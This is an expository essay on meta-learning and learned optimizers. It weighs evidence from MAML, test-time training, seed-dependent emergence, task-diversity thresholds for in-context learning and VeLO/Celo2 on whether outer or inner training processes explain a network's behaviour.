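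Miconi's control experiments show how much the separate loops mattered. Without plasticity, the networks failed even on the training tasks, and doubling their size did not help. Plastic connections among only ten neurons restored much of the ability, so the difference was not due to a large increase in memory. When Miconi replaced evolution with a single lifetime of 1,000 successive tasks, performance on the withheld task stayed at chance.

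In this system, more of one process could not make up for the lack of another. A defender of the single-process view can accept this, because two processes of the same kind may still have different effects if one starts over in every lifetime and the other does not. The tasks were also very simple, and Miconi calls them closer to learning to memorize than to learning to learn in general.

### Weights that change during use

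Test-time training blurs the boundary in language models too, by changing some of the weights as the model reads. The idea is old, but most earlier versions started from weights that had not been prepared for it. Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, meta-train the starting weights W₀. In the simplest form of their method, the model predicts each token t, compares the prediction with the actual token and takes a gradient step on the loss ℓₜ:

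Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ − η∇ℓₜ(Wₜ₋₁).

Ordinary training would choose W₀ to lower the average of ℓₜ(W₀), as if the weights would stay fixed. Their outer loop instead lowers the average of ℓₜ(Wₜ₋₁), the model's loss after learning from the text so far. This requires differentiating through the inner updates, as when meta-training a learned optimizer. The outer loop is therefore both pre-training and meta-training, and the inner loop is both training and inference.

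In a toy transformer without attention, test-time training barely improved predictions when it began from ordinary starting weights. When it began from meta-trained weights, it came close to the performance of full attention, which can look back at every earlier token. The full method updates part of the last quarter of the network after every 1,000 tokens or so, and uses attention for the most recent 8,000. In models with 3 billion weights, it still predicted better than full attention at 128,000 tokens, and processed the input 2.7 times as fast. But it was poor at exact recall. When the models had to find a hidden passkey in 128,000 tokens, full attention succeeded 99% of the time and test-time training 6%.

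During the first 1,000 tokens, before any update, the model performs the same computation as the full-attention model and differs only in its weights, yet it predicts better. Tandon and colleagues suggest that an ordinary model's weights have to suit all later text as well, while their model's weights only have to suit the current stretch because updates will follow. If so, the model's behavior before its first update depends on meta-training having prepared it for updates, which can't be determined from how fast its weights are changing or what they are currently doing.

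A model does not always need a specially prepared starting point. *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026) describes a way to add test-time updates to models that developers have already released. The method raised the score of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model, by 5.6 points on a test of questions about long documents.

Some evidence also counts against treating every inner loop as a memory trained to lower its own loss. Hope and several related designs learn to link keys to values, as linear attention does. *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention* (2026) reports that reversing the inner updates in such systems, so that they raise the inner loss, always preserved performance on the task and sometimes improved it. If the memory had been useful because it fitted the values, reversing the updates should have made it useless.

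This happens because the learned projections can compensate for the change of sign. In the small example, a reversed update stores −3 instead of 3, but it stores 3 if outer training makes the projection produce −3 as the value. The outer training therefore explains the network's success better than the inner loss does. This objection does not directly apply to Tandon and colleagues' method, whose inner loss is the prediction error itself.

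### Speed does not determine origin

Explaining the origin of a behavior requires knowing which process shaped which, and Hope's chain of blocks shows that this can't be determined from update frequency. Behrouz and colleagues describe several ways to connect the blocks. In the nested version, each slower block's level learns the starting state of the next faster block. In another version, the blocks work side by side and the slowest level learns all their starting states. Both versions could have the same update frequencies, but a middle block would be part of the origin of the fastest block's starting state only in the nested version.

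A frozen learned optimizer raises a similar problem. When Moudgil and colleagues trained a language model with their finished rule, the rule's parameters φ had an update frequency of zero, the same as a constant that a person types into Adam. Update frequency therefore does not distinguish a value produced by meta-training from one that a person chose. Behrouz and colleagues place a learned optimizer's parameters at the slowest level, assuming that they train along with the model's other weights in pre-training. That assumption does not hold for a rule whose meta-training ended before the language model existed.

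They draw a related distinction in a footnote, where they explain that their "levels" refer to a procedure, whereas in classical multi-level optimization the problems themselves form a hierarchy. Meta-training has such a hierarchy, because the score of φ is by definition the result of inner training with φ. Momentum doesn't, because nothing adjusts a network's weights according to how well the momentum remembers past gradients, even though the momentum's level is inside the weights' level.

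A defender can reply that the theory covers knowledge transfer between levels as well as frequency. One level can learn another's starting state, generate its weights or supply its data, and a description that includes these connections can record which process shaped which. But then the connections explain where a behavior came from, and they again distinguish meta-training from momentum, even if both are memories updated by gradient steps.

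### How many levels there are

If plain gradient descent has one level and momentum adds another, the number of levels depends on how finely someone describes the optimizer. Behrouz and colleagues find a further internal optimization in Muon, a newer optimizer that repeatedly adjusts its momentum before each weight update. Miconi worries about this kind of arbitrariness, since a programmer can write almost any process as a loop. He proposes that a loop counts as a learning loop only if each pass acquires new, unpredictable information, stores it and uses it within the same pass. One loop is "meta" to another if what it learns should improve the other's learning.

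This test separates linear-attention memory from momentum, which Behrouz and colleagues treat alike. A linear-attention memory resets with each text, stores facts from it and uses them before the text ends, so it forms a learning loop inside training. Momentum starts and ends with the same run as the weights, so it is part of their loop. Behrouz and colleagues hope to build a system that never resets. The test is harder to apply to such a system because it is unclear where one pass would end.

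The length of the regress of origins also depends partly on how training is described. Moudgil and colleagues' meta-training can count as one link in the chain or as 100,000, one for each update of φ. Describing momentum as an inner learner also splits the path from the training rule to the final weight into smaller steps. But splitting steps or merging levels does not change how far back the causes go. If someone calls meta-training and inner training a single long process, the final weight of 0.643 in the one-weight model still depends on the share of steep tasks, which a person chose.

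## How much the outer process fixes and how much the inner process learns

When a meta-trained network does well on a new task after a short inner run, the outer process may have supplied almost everything the task needs, or only an ability to learn quickly, leaving the inner process to learn the rest. Researchers can separate these possibilities by switching off part of the inner process, changing the variety of tasks, or repeating the training with different random numbers. The results of these experiments are the first real test of the four views.

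### Freezing the inner process

In MAML, which meta-trains starting weights θ, each inner run takes a few gradient steps on a handful of labeled examples, called the support set. With a single step, this gives

θ′ = θ − α∇L_support(θ).

The outer loop then changes θ to lower the loss of θ′ on other examples from the same task, summed over many tasks. In a standard test, the network receives one or five labeled images from each of five unfamiliar classes and has to sort new images into those classes, where guessing would be right 20% of the time.

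Raghu, Raghu and colleagues (2019) asked in *Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?* whether the inner run changes what the network extracts from an image, or whether the starting weights already contain good enough features. Their network had four convolutional layers, which extract features, and a final layer, the head, which turns them into class scores. They meta-trained it with MAML as usual, but at test time they stopped the inner run from changing some of the layers.

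| Layers frozen at test time | Accuracy, one example per class | Accuracy, five examples per class |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 63.1% |
| First | 46.5% | 63.0% |
| First two | 46.4% | 62.6% |
| First three | 46.3% | 61.2% |
| All four | 46.3% | 61.0% |

Freezing all four convolutional layers during the inner run lowered accuracy by 0.6 percentage points with one example per class and by 2.1 with five. The head still had to change, because its first output might stand for dogs in one task and airplanes in the next. Raghu and colleagues also measured how similar each layer's activity was before and after the inner run, on a scale from 0 to 1. The convolutional layers scored above 0.9 and the head below 0.5.

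The frozen layers got their weights from meta-training in which inner runs did change them, and this test does not show whether those changes were necessary for finding good features. Raghu and colleagues therefore stopped inner runs from changing these layers during meta-training too, leaving only the head to adjust. Accuracy was 46.7% with one example and 61.5% with five, close to full MAML. At test time they could even discard the head and classify each new image by comparing its features with those of the labeled examples.

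The results on this benchmark suggest that the outermost process explains the behavior. That process had already fixed most of what the network does with an unfamiliar class before the network saw any examples of it. The inner run mainly explains why the network assigns a given class to one output rather than another.

The freezing experiment tested new classes, but its training and test images came from the same dataset. Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues tried MAML on a much wider range of tasks in *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers* (2022). They made each task from a set of handwritten digits by applying a random linear transformation to the pixels and shuffling the labels, so features that suit one task may not suit the next. After 99 examples, a network with MAML's starting weights classified the next digit correctly 54% of the time, compared with 70% for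 ordinary training without a meta-trained start. On two harder sets of color images, MAML was slightly ahead, but both methods were close to chance. Kirsch and colleagues suggest that MAML may have done poorly because it relies on reusing features. If so, the result of the freezing experiment is partly due to its narrow range of tasks.

Freezing can also hide what the outer process supplied, because MAML scores only performance after the inner run. Suppose a task is to move a single weight w to a target c, with loss ½(w − c)². One gradient step of size 1 reaches the target from any starting point, so every starting weight gets a perfect score, even if its loss was high before the step.

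Natural selection works in a similar way when it acts on animals that have already learned. A simulation can model evolution as selection of a network's starting weights. Each network trains, the simulation ranks the networks by their performance after training, and offspring inherit the untrained weights with small random changes. Over thousands of generations, newborn networks may perform no better than before, even though they come to learn about ten times as fast. If an experimenter froze learning in these networks, evolution would seem to have contributed nothing. Its contribution appears only when the experimenter trains networks with different starting weights and compares them, in line with the comparison view.

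### When it pays not to learn

The outer process can also determine whether there is any inner learning. Lange and Sprekeler (2020), in *Learning Not to Learn*, worked out when a learner should adapt and when it should follow a fixed choice. Their learner lives for T turns and pulls one of two levers on each turn. The safe lever always pays 0. The risky lever has an average payoff μ, which stays the same for a lifetime but differs between lifetimes:

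μ ~ N(−1, σ_p²), and each reward r ~ N(μ, σ_l²).

Here N(m, s²) is a bell curve with mean m and standard deviation s. The spread σ_p measures the variety of tasks, and σ_l is the noise in single rewards, which determines how long it takes to learn μ. The best plan is to pull the risky lever n times and then settle on whichever lever seems better. The best n is

n* = argmaxₙ { −n + E[(T − n) · μ · p(μ̂ > 0)] }.

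The first term is the cost of exploring, since the risky lever loses 1 per pull on average. The second is the expected payoff over the remaining T − n turns, when the learner uses the risky lever only if its estimate μ̂ is positive. That estimate combines the average reward so far, r̄, with the prior expectation of −1:

μ̂ = (n r̄/σ_l² − 1/σ_p²) / (n/σ_l² + 1/σ_p²).

With σ_p = 1, the risky lever is the better one in 16% of lifetimes. The formula then gives these values:

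| Noise σ_l | Lifetime T | Best number of exploratory pulls | Expected total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 2 | 2.3 |
| 1.5 | 100 | 3 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1,000 | about 22 | 25 |

In the third row, a learner that never explores misses the better lever in about one lifetime in six. It should still not explore, because finding out which lever is better would take too many of its 100 turns to be worthwhile. Fixed behavior can therefore be the best response even when the environment varies, if the variation takes too long to learn.

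Lange and Sprekeler then trained recurrent networks on many combinations of task variety and noise. To measure exploration, they tested the networks with a risky lever that always averaged −1, so every pull of it counted as exploration. The networks fell into the two regimes predicted by the theory, and the boundary between them moved with the lifetime, also as predicted. Networks from the non-learning regime kept choosing the safe lever even in lifetimes when the risky one was better.

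A similar effect appeared in a small maze with three kinds of reward. The smallest reward was always in the same place, while the medium and large ones moved between lifetimes, and the large one had the most possible locations. Agents trained with short lifetimes always walked to the small reward. As training lifetimes got longer, agents searched for the medium reward and eventually for the large one. Agents did worse when their lifetime in testing differed from their lifetime in training.

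These experiments support the outermost-process view more strongly than the freezing experiment does. Task variety, noise and lifetime are properties of the meta-training setup, and together they predict whether the finished network learns during its lifetime.

### A thousand networks at the boundary

The prediction becomes unreliable near the boundary between the two regimes. In the second row of the table, where σ_l is 1.5, the expected total reward is 0 with no exploratory pulls, −0.22 with one, 0.17 with two, 0.18 with three and −0.11 with four. The reward peaks at both zero and three pulls, so a training process that makes small improvements can get stuck at zero, because going from zero pulls to one lowers the reward.

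Lange and Sprekeler trained 1,000 networks with settings close to the boundary, on the side where learning was slightly better. The networks had the same tasks and objective but different random starting weights. Some never pulled the risky lever, while others explored and adapted. Farther from the boundary, all 1,000 networks behaved alike.

The random seed, the number from which a computer generates all the random values in a run, caused the split. The outcome was chance in the sense that this cause has no systematic connection to the task, even though the same seed in the same program gives the same network again. One seed is more suitable for learners than another only because its starting weights happened to lie on one side of a divide.

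The task distribution explains why some proportion of networks become learners, and the seed explains why a particular network is among them. This matches Sober's distinction between explaining a population and explaining an individual.

But a seed explains very little beyond its own case. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, point out that one seed gives unrelated starting weights in models of different sizes, so a lucky seed's advantage doesn't carry over to a larger model, though the probability of success does. They trained small transformers from hundreds of seeds to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits. At many model sizes, the runs split into a cluster that succeeded and one that failed. As the models grew, the most common result jumped suddenly from failure to success, but the share of successful runs mostly rose gradually.

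The same pattern appeared in Qwen2.5, a family of released language models. Researchers replaced the last attention layer and the output layer with random weights, then retrained the whole model on news text mixed with multiple-choice questions, using 80 different seeds. When 10% of the data were questions, the runs of the 0.5-billion-weight model split into two clusters. Runs in one cluster almost never produced a valid answer, while those in the other reached at least the 25% accuracy expected from guessing. The 1.5-billion-weight model had no failing cluster with the same mixture. Because these runs started from trained models, they only approximate the variation between models trained from scratch.

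Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied Pythia, a set of language models trained from scratch, with ten seeds for each size and copies saved throughout training. Some of the smallest models never learned to continue a repeated sequence of numbers, while all ten models with 160 million weights did, though at different times.

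Baherwani and colleagues also looked for what changed inside a model when the ability appeared. They took the attention patterns of 16 attention heads (the units that select which earlier tokens to use) from a copy of the model saved just after the ability appeared, and imposed them on a copy saved just before. The earlier copy then showed most of the ability. This favors the finished-mechanism view, because the attention patterns explain how a model performs the task whatever its seed, although the seed explains why one model acquired the ability before another.

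### From memorizing tasks to learning new ones

Aswadi and colleagues confirmed that transformers shift from memorizing to generalizing as the number of training tasks grows. Other experiments show where the shift happens and what else affects it.

Kirsch and colleagues studied the shift with their transformed digits. Their transformer read a series of up to 100 images with labels and predicted each label before seeing it. With few training tasks, the network memorized them and gained nothing from further examples. With more tasks, it used the examples to recognize familiar tasks but failed on new ones. With at least 8,192 tasks and a large enough network, it learned new tasks from their examples. A transformer meta-trained only on digits classified pictures of clothing with 62% accuracy after 99 examples.

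The seed mattered here as well. In a separate experiment with 32 seeds for each number of tasks, nearly every run either memorized or generalized. Generalizing runs first appeared at about 6,000 tasks, and with many more tasks every run generalized.

The number of tasks and the makeup of each training batch, both set from outside the network, affected how soon it began to learn in context. Training often stalled for tens of thousands of steps before this learning began, and more tasks made the stall longer. Giving some of the examples in each batch the same arrangement of labels removed the stall completely.

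Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, used a setting in which both strategies have exact formulas. Each task is a list of eight numbers, w. The network sees up to 16 inputs x with outputs y = w·x + noise, and predicts the next output. If it trains on M tasks, w⁽¹⁾ to w⁽ᴹ⁾, the two best estimates of w are

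- memorizing: ŵ = Σᵢ pᵢ w⁽ⁱ⁾, where pᵢ is proportional to exp(−Σⱼ(yⱼ − w⁽ⁱ⁾·xⱼ)²/2σ²)
- generalizing: ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy

The memorizing estimate is an average of the training tasks, weighted by how well each fits the examples. The generalizing estimate, known as ridge regression, is best when w can be any list of numbers drawn from a bell curve. For example, suppose w is a single number, the only training tasks are w = 1 and w = −1, and the noise variance σ² is 0.25. After one example with x = 1 and y = 3, the memorizing estimate is almost exactly 1, and no example could push it above 1. The generalizing estimate is 3/1.25 = 2.4.

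The memorizing formula always gives the lowest possible training loss. Raventós and colleagues found a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. More training on the same tasks moved the transformer toward memorizing below the threshold and toward the generalizing formula above it, even though its training loss then stayed higher than necessary. A smaller transformer had a lower threshold, between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, also lowered the threshold.

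Above the threshold, calculating the best response to the training tasks therefore predicts the wrong strategy. The network's size and the weight decay also affect which strategy it adopts.

Later work has found the transition in other settings. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that the transition persists when the training tasks have more structure and does not depend on the test tasks. In *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026), the loss on new tasks rises during training when there are few training tasks and falls when there are many. Kwon (2026), in *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*, argues for measuring diversity by how many separate directions the tasks cover rather than how many tasks there are, so a thousand near-copies of one task would add little diversity.

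### A contest between simple and accurate strategies

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain the transition by a trade-off. They model a transformer's prediction as a mixture of the memorizing prediction M and the generalizing prediction G:

prediction = s(η)·M + (1 − s(η))·G.

The function s turns any number η into a share between 0 and 1, with s(0) = ½. After N training steps on D tasks,

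η = γN^(1−α)·ΔL(D) − ΔK(D)^β.

ΔL is how much lower the training loss is with memorizing than with generalizing. The last term is the penalty for memorizing's greater complexity, which grows with the number of tasks to store. Wurgaft and colleagues estimated complexity by compressing the code and data that each strategy needs. Early in training, N is small, so the penalty outweighs the advantage in loss and the network generalizes. As N grows, the advantage may come to outweigh the penalty, and the network switches to memorizing.

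The model has only three fitted numbers, α, β and γ, which were estimated from a transformer's outputs in each setting. Without access to the transformer's weights, the model then predicted its outputs for numbers of tasks and training steps left out of the fit. For regression, it accounted for 97% of the variation on average.

Setting η to zero gives the time at which memorizing takes over:

N* = [ΔK(D)^β / (γΔL(D))]^(1/(1−α)).

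If α were 0.5, doubling the ratio of the penalty to the advantage would quadruple this time. With many tasks, a network may therefore appear to generalize permanently only because training ended before N*. Even with many tasks, Wurgaft and colleagues saw their transformers drift slowly toward memorizing. This conflicts with the findings of Raventós and colleagues, who saw steady movement toward generalizing and the same threshold after training for four times as long. Wurgaft and colleagues allow that N* could become infinite if the two strategies make almost the same predictions.

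Their success supports an expanded outermost-process view, which includes training length and a preference for simple strategies as well as the tasks. But the preference comes partly from the network, since widening its layers reduced the fitted penalty on complexity and led to more memorizing. The model also describes average tendencies and has no term for the random seed.

### Changing the speed of learning and nothing else

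Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, came closest to an experiment that could decide between the views. They trained a two-layer transformer on sequences from K Markov chains, which are random processes where the next symbol, one of ten, depends only on the current one. The network has to count which symbols have followed the current one so far in order to generalize, whereas memorizing requires it to recognize the chain and recall its probabilities.

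The threshold was about 94 chains. Gibson and colleagues trained 64 networks with different seeds on 94 chains. Each network either learned to generalize early or had still not done so after 50,000 training steps.

They suspected that two circuits inside the network competed, and that whichever predicted better early on received most of the further training. To test this, they slowed the learning of one part of the generalizing circuit by scaling down its gradients. The threshold roughly doubled, although the tasks, objective and architecture stayed the same. In another experiment, they sped up memorization by giving the network the identity of the chain it was processing, and the threshold rose about tenfold.

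The first experiment shows that changing only the training speed can determine which strategy a network adopts. The tasks therefore influence which strategy it adopts but do not fully determine it. Wurgaft and colleagues could fit new values of their three numbers to the slowed network, but they could not have predicted the change from the loss and complexity of the two strategies.

It also bears on the view that all levels are one kind of process. Relative speed determined the outcome, which supports that view's emphasis on timescales. But Behrouz and colleagues order levels by update frequency, which would not distinguish the slowed circuit from the other one, because both changed at every training step.

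Another part of the work supports the finished-mechanism view. In a memorizing network, one layer averages information from the whole sequence into a list of numbers that identifies the chain. When Gibson and colleagues replaced this list with one from another chain's sequence, the network's predictions followed the other chain. Someone who knew only the training history could not have told where in the network to make that change.

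With somewhat more than 94 chains, networks generalized at first and memorized later, and the delay grew with the number of chains. From that growth, Gibson and colleagues estimated a second threshold at about 7,000 chains, above which the network would never memorize, probably because it could not store so many. This suggests that both sides of the earlier disagreement could be right for different numbers of tasks, although the estimate is an extrapolation from one small network.

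### An experiment with all three levels

The MAML experiments have an outer process and an inner run but no in-context learning. The transformer experiments have training and in-context learning, but a hand-written rule trains the network. Researchers could test the views on all three levels by using learned optimizers to train Gibson and colleagues' transformer on 94 chains. They would meta-train several optimizers on each of two collections of tasks, run every optimizer with the same 64 seeds, and count how many networks generalize. This would be a crossed experiment of the kind described earlier, in a setting where small causes have large effects.

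A learned optimizer controls how fast each part of a network learns, so the slowed-circuit result is a reason to expect a difference. With 64 seeds per optimizer, the standard error of the difference between two shares near one half would be about 9 percentage points, so a 25-point difference would be hard to attribute to the choice of seeds. If that difference were also larger than those between optimizers from the same collection, meta-training would explain part of why a network learns in context rather than memorizing.

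A further run could replace each learned optimizer with a hand-written rule that gives each part of the network the same learning speed as the optimizer did. If the share of generalizing networks stayed the same, meta-training would affect generalization only through those speeds, and it would not matter whether a person or an outer loop had set them. Defenders of the finished mechanism and of the single-process view would both welcome that result. If the share changed, the optimizer would also have affected generalization in some other way, and researchers would have to look for the cause in its weights or its training tasks.

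Repeating the experiment with 10 chains and with 10,000 would test the view that we must specify a comparison before naming the level that matters most. If the choice of optimizer mattered at 94 chains but hardly at all at 10 or 10,000, no single figure could describe how much meta-training contributes. If the choice of optimizer had about the same effect at all three, specifying a comparison would be less necessary.

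## Whether a learned optimizer's generality comes from its training tasks or its designers

That experiment would need learned optimizers that can train networks unlike any in their meta-training. Several now have considerable ability to do this, which researchers call meta-generalization. On the outermost-process view, the ability comes from the tasks on which meta-training adjusted φ. But people write the formula that contains φ, and a good enough formula might work almost everywhere even if φ contributed little. VeLO and Celo2 make a useful comparison because VeLO's meta-training took about 2.9 million chip-hours and Celo2's took about 4.5.

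### VeLO and the case for scale

In *VeLO*, Metz, Harrison and colleagues (2022) tested whether learned optimizers would benefit from scale as language models had. They trained a single optimizer using about 4,000 TPU-months of compute (a TPU is Google's machine-learning chip), on about a thousand times as many tasks as the 6,000 in their 2020 work.

VeLO has two tiers. In the upper tier, a recurrent network with 512 units runs once for each grid of weights in the network that VeLO is training, such as the connections into one layer. It receives the mean and variance of those weights, running averages of their gradients and squared gradients, the current loss, and the fraction of the run completed. In the lower tier, a tiny network with two layers of four units computes the change to each weight. The upper network's output sets the weights of the lower one, so the rule for a layer can change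 during a run. This design saves computation because only the tiny network runs for every weight.

Each meta-training task combined a randomly chosen network type, dataset, loss function, size and activation function. The networks included transformers, image networks, recurrent networks and other learned optimizers. Metz and colleagues also altered some tasks, for example by lowering the numerical precision. They chose quick tasks more often than slow ones to save computation.

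The meta-objective was the training loss at the end of the run. The researchers used evolution strategies to estimate its gradient from complete runs, and they rescaled each task's gradient to the same length before averaging so that tasks with large losses would not dominate.

On every task in a benchmark of 83, VeLO beat 15 hand-designed optimizers with tuned learning rates. On about half the tasks, Adam with a tuned learning rate would have needed more than four times as many steps to reach the same loss. On more than 85% of the 83 tasks, a single run with VeLO beat the best of 1,000 settings of NAdamW, a variant of Adam. VeLO has no settings to tune, but it must be given the length of the run in advance.

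The 83 tasks were similar to those in meta-training, and each took less than an hour on one chip. VeLO also did well on some unfamiliar problems, such as detecting objects in photographs. It mostly failed outside the range of its meta-training tasks. It fell behind on models with more than about 500 million weights, and few meta-training tasks used models even 5% of that size. Its performance also worsened as runs approached and then passed 200,000 steps, the length of the longest meta-training runs. Meta-training included no reinforcement learning, and a simulated four-legged robot learned to walk less well with VeLO than with Adam. In one setup, the robot trained with VeLO learned only to stand still.

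The outermost-process view would predict this pattern. But when Moudgil and colleagues used both optimizers to train a language model with 1.3 billion weights, VeLO failed and Celo2 did not, although the model was about a million times as large as anything in Celo2's meta-training. Celo2 also matched AdamW, a common variant of Adam, on three Atari games, where VeLO stalled at much lower scores. VeLO therefore did not generalize this far even with a wide range of training tasks, and Celo2 did so without one.

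### Celo2's update, step by step

Celo2 changes the weights in six steps:

1. It updates its running averages (accumulators). There are three of past gradients, with fading factors of 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999, and one of squared gradients, with a factor of 0.95. Others average the squared gradients over each row and column of a weight matrix.
2. For each weight, it combines these averages with the current gradient and the weight itself, and rescales each kind of input to a typical size of 1.
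3. A small network with two layers of eight units turns these inputs into a single number, the proposed change.
4. It orthogonalizes the proposed changes to each weight matrix, which makes them about equally strong in every direction.
5. It divides the result by its root mean square, so that the typical change is 1.
6. It multiplies the result by a step size η and subtracts it from the weights, along with a small fraction of the weights themselves (weight decay).

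Meta-training adjusts only the small network in the third step. People wrote the rest, and they choose the step size and weight decay for each new task. The step size follows a hand-written schedule, rising at the start of the run and then falling to zero. When Celo2 is used to train a language model, Adam still updates some of the weights, including the embeddings, which represent individual tokens.

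Orthogonalization comes from the hand-designed optimizer Muon. A matrix of changes is a sum of separate directions, each with a strength s. After scaling the whole matrix to length 1, the procedure applies

s ← 3.4445s − 4.7750s³ + 2.0315s⁵

five times. It does this by multiplying matrices, without having to find the directions first. Suppose a two-by-two matrix has strengths of 3 and 0.3. Scaling makes them 0.995 and 0.0995, and after five rounds they are 0.70 and 0.71. The normalization in the fifth step then raises them to 1.41 and 1.42.

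The fourth and fifth steps discard most of the small network's information about the size of the update and the relative strength of its directions. The formula and the person who tunes η determine the step size instead, so Celo2 can train a billion-weight model without having learned from thumbnails how large its steps should be.

### Updating the rule before a run ends

Celo2's meta-training took little compute, partly because its tasks were tiny and partly because it updated φ every 50 steps, up to 40 times in an inner run. VeLO's meta-training updated φ only after complete inner runs. Moudgil and colleagues estimated the slopes with persistent evolution strategies, a method from Vicol and colleagues that keeps a running total of perturbations.

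The total is needed because each piece of a run starts from weights that earlier pieces produced. If an estimate takes those weights as given, it leaves out φ's effect on them. Persistent evolution strategies continue a separate inner run for each series of random perturbations. For piece k, the contribution to the slope is

ĝₖ = (1/Nσ²) Σ ξₖLₖ, with ξₖ = ε₁ + ε₂ + … + εₖ.

Lₖ is the loss during the piece, and εₖ is the new perturbation for that piece. Ordinary evolution strategies on a truncated run would use εₖ in place of the total ξₖ.

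The one-weight model shows the difference. Let a = 1, let the current step size be 0, and let each piece be a single step. With perturbations ε₁ and ε₂, the loss after the second step is ½(1 − ε₁)²(1 − ε₂)². If each perturbation is 0.1 or −0.1, there are four equally likely combinations:

| ε₁ | ε₂ | Loss after the second step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.328 |
| 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.490 |
| −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.490 |
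| −0.1 | −0.1 | 0.732 |

Multiplying each loss by ε₂, averaging and dividing by 0.01 gives a slope of −1.01. Multiplying by the total ε₁ + ε₂ instead gives −2.02. The true slope is −2, so the truncated estimate includes only the half that comes through the second step.

The two methods also suited different meta-objectives. Complete runs made it easy to score VeLO on its final loss, whereas Moudgil and colleagues scored Celo2 on its average loss over the run.

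### What the ablations remove

Moudgil and colleagues ran ablations on a simpler version of Celo2, removing or changing one part at a time and measuring how much worse it performed. This version has no orthogonalization and applies the small network to every weight. They used each variant to train a language model with 30 million weights, tuning the step size each time.

| Change | Final validation loss |
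|---|---|
| None | 3.812 |
| No task augmentation in meta-training | 4.417 |
| Four units per layer in the small network | 4.128 |
| No normalization of the output | 3.961 |
| A learned magnitude as well as a direction | 3.900 |

Making the small network larger did not help either, with a loss of 3.857 for 16 units per layer and 3.869 for 32.

Task augmentation mattered most. At the start of each inner run in meta-training, the researchers drew a random factor τ between 0.001 and 1,000. They divided the starting weights by τ and multiplied the weights by τ whenever the network used them. This changes how the network learns but not its initial outputs. In the one-weight model, it has the same effect as multiplying the steepness a by τ², so with τ = 10, a task with a = 1 behaves like one with a = 100. This turns a few tasks into many, and no single fixed step size suits them all.

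People added the augmentation because they knew that a good optimizer should cope with weights on any scale, so this result doesn't clearly favor tasks over design. Normalizing the output is another way to use much the same knowledge. Since designers can build what they know into the tasks as well as the formula, attributing an optimizer's generality to its task distribution may partly mean attributing it to its designers.

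Comparing Celo2 with Muon tests the learned part more directly. One version of Celo2 differs from Muon only in that it orthogonalizes the output of a small learned network instead of ordinary momentum, which is a hand-written formula. On a language model with 124 million weights, this version ended with a loss of 3.35588 and Muon with 3.35636. Celo2 had the lower loss for most of the run, but the final difference of about 0.0005 could easily be due to chance. The default version of Celo2 did slightly worse than Muon, at 3.36785.

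The learned part made more difference in Celo, Celo2's 2025 predecessor, which has no orthogonalization. *Celo* scores an optimizer by dividing the final loss of the best-tuned Adam run by the optimizer's final loss, then averaging the middle half of the results. A score above 1 is better than Adam. Celo scored 1.20 over 17 unfamiliar tasks, and 1.06 when the researchers replaced its learned update rule with Adam but kept a learned step-size schedule.

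### Without tuning for each task

Moudgil and colleagues usually tried seven step sizes for each task, and three weight decay values for language models. They also tuned AdamW, so the comparison with it was fair. VeLO, however, sets its own step sizes, which is an important kind of generality for users who can't do several runs.

*Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History*, from October 2026, compares learned optimizers on 12 tasks without tuning them for each task. On average, VeLO did 4.46% better than Adam with standard settings, and Celo2 did 6.01% worse. The tasks used small language, image and graph models, so this result does not contradict Celo2's success on large models with a tuned step size. But it suggests that much of Celo2's generality depends on a person choosing that step size.

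The best result in this comparison, a gain of 5.32%, came from the paper's own optimizer, though it left the embeddings and output layer of the language models to Adam. Its meta-training took 0.87 GPU-hours on four small classification tasks, and the largest network had 8,450 weights. People restricted what this optimizer can do even more than they did with Celo2. During meta-training, it stored averages of the last gradient, the 2 before it, the 4 before those, and so on up to 32. For each group of up to 256 weights, it computes

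change = −s(a₁S₁ + a₂S₂ + … + a₆S₆),

where the S's are the stored averages, the a's are positive shares that add up to 1, and s is a scale between 0 and 2. A learned network with 37,389 parameters chooses the shares and the scale. Whatever it has learned, it can only mix past gradients, which limits how badly it can go wrong on an unfamiliar task.

The learned shares still matter. In one test on a vision transformer with the scale fixed at 1, all three runs with learned shares finished, while all three with equal shares diverged. In a small image network, switching to equal shares early in training raised the accumulated training loss by 16 to 17%, even with the learned scale. Unlike in the comparison with Muon, a simple substitute for the learned part did much worse. On the largest language model, with 109.5 million weights, the optimizer only matched Adam.

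### The same tasks with different designs

To separate the effects of tasks and design, researchers have to vary one while keeping the other fixed. *Celo* comes close by meta-training five designs on the same four image tasks, with and without task augmentation. One design is a version of VeLO with 64 units in its recurrent network instead of 512.

| Design | Score without augmentation | Score with augmentation |
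|---|---|---|
| Adam with learned settings | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Recurrent network that informs a small network | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| Small network alone | 0.89 | 1.05 |
| Reduced VeLO | 0.90 | 1.01 |
| Celo | 1.07 | 1.20 |

In this table, design accounts for 79% of the variance, augmentation for 16% and their interaction for 5%. Lewontin warned that such percentages depend on what is being compared. Here, leaving out the weakest design lowers design's share to 54% and raises augmentation's to 40%. The four underlying tasks were also the same throughout, so the table can't be used to estimate what a wider range of tasks would add.

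With augmentation, the reduced VeLO was about level with tuned Adam on these 17 tasks, which came from the benchmark of 83, while the full VeLO had beaten tuned Adam on all 83. *Celo* reports that the reduced VeLO's smaller size does little harm, so the full VeLO's wider range of training tasks probably explains part of the gap. But the full VeLO also had far more computing and a different meta-objective, and its benchmark runs lasted 10,000 steps instead of 2,000.

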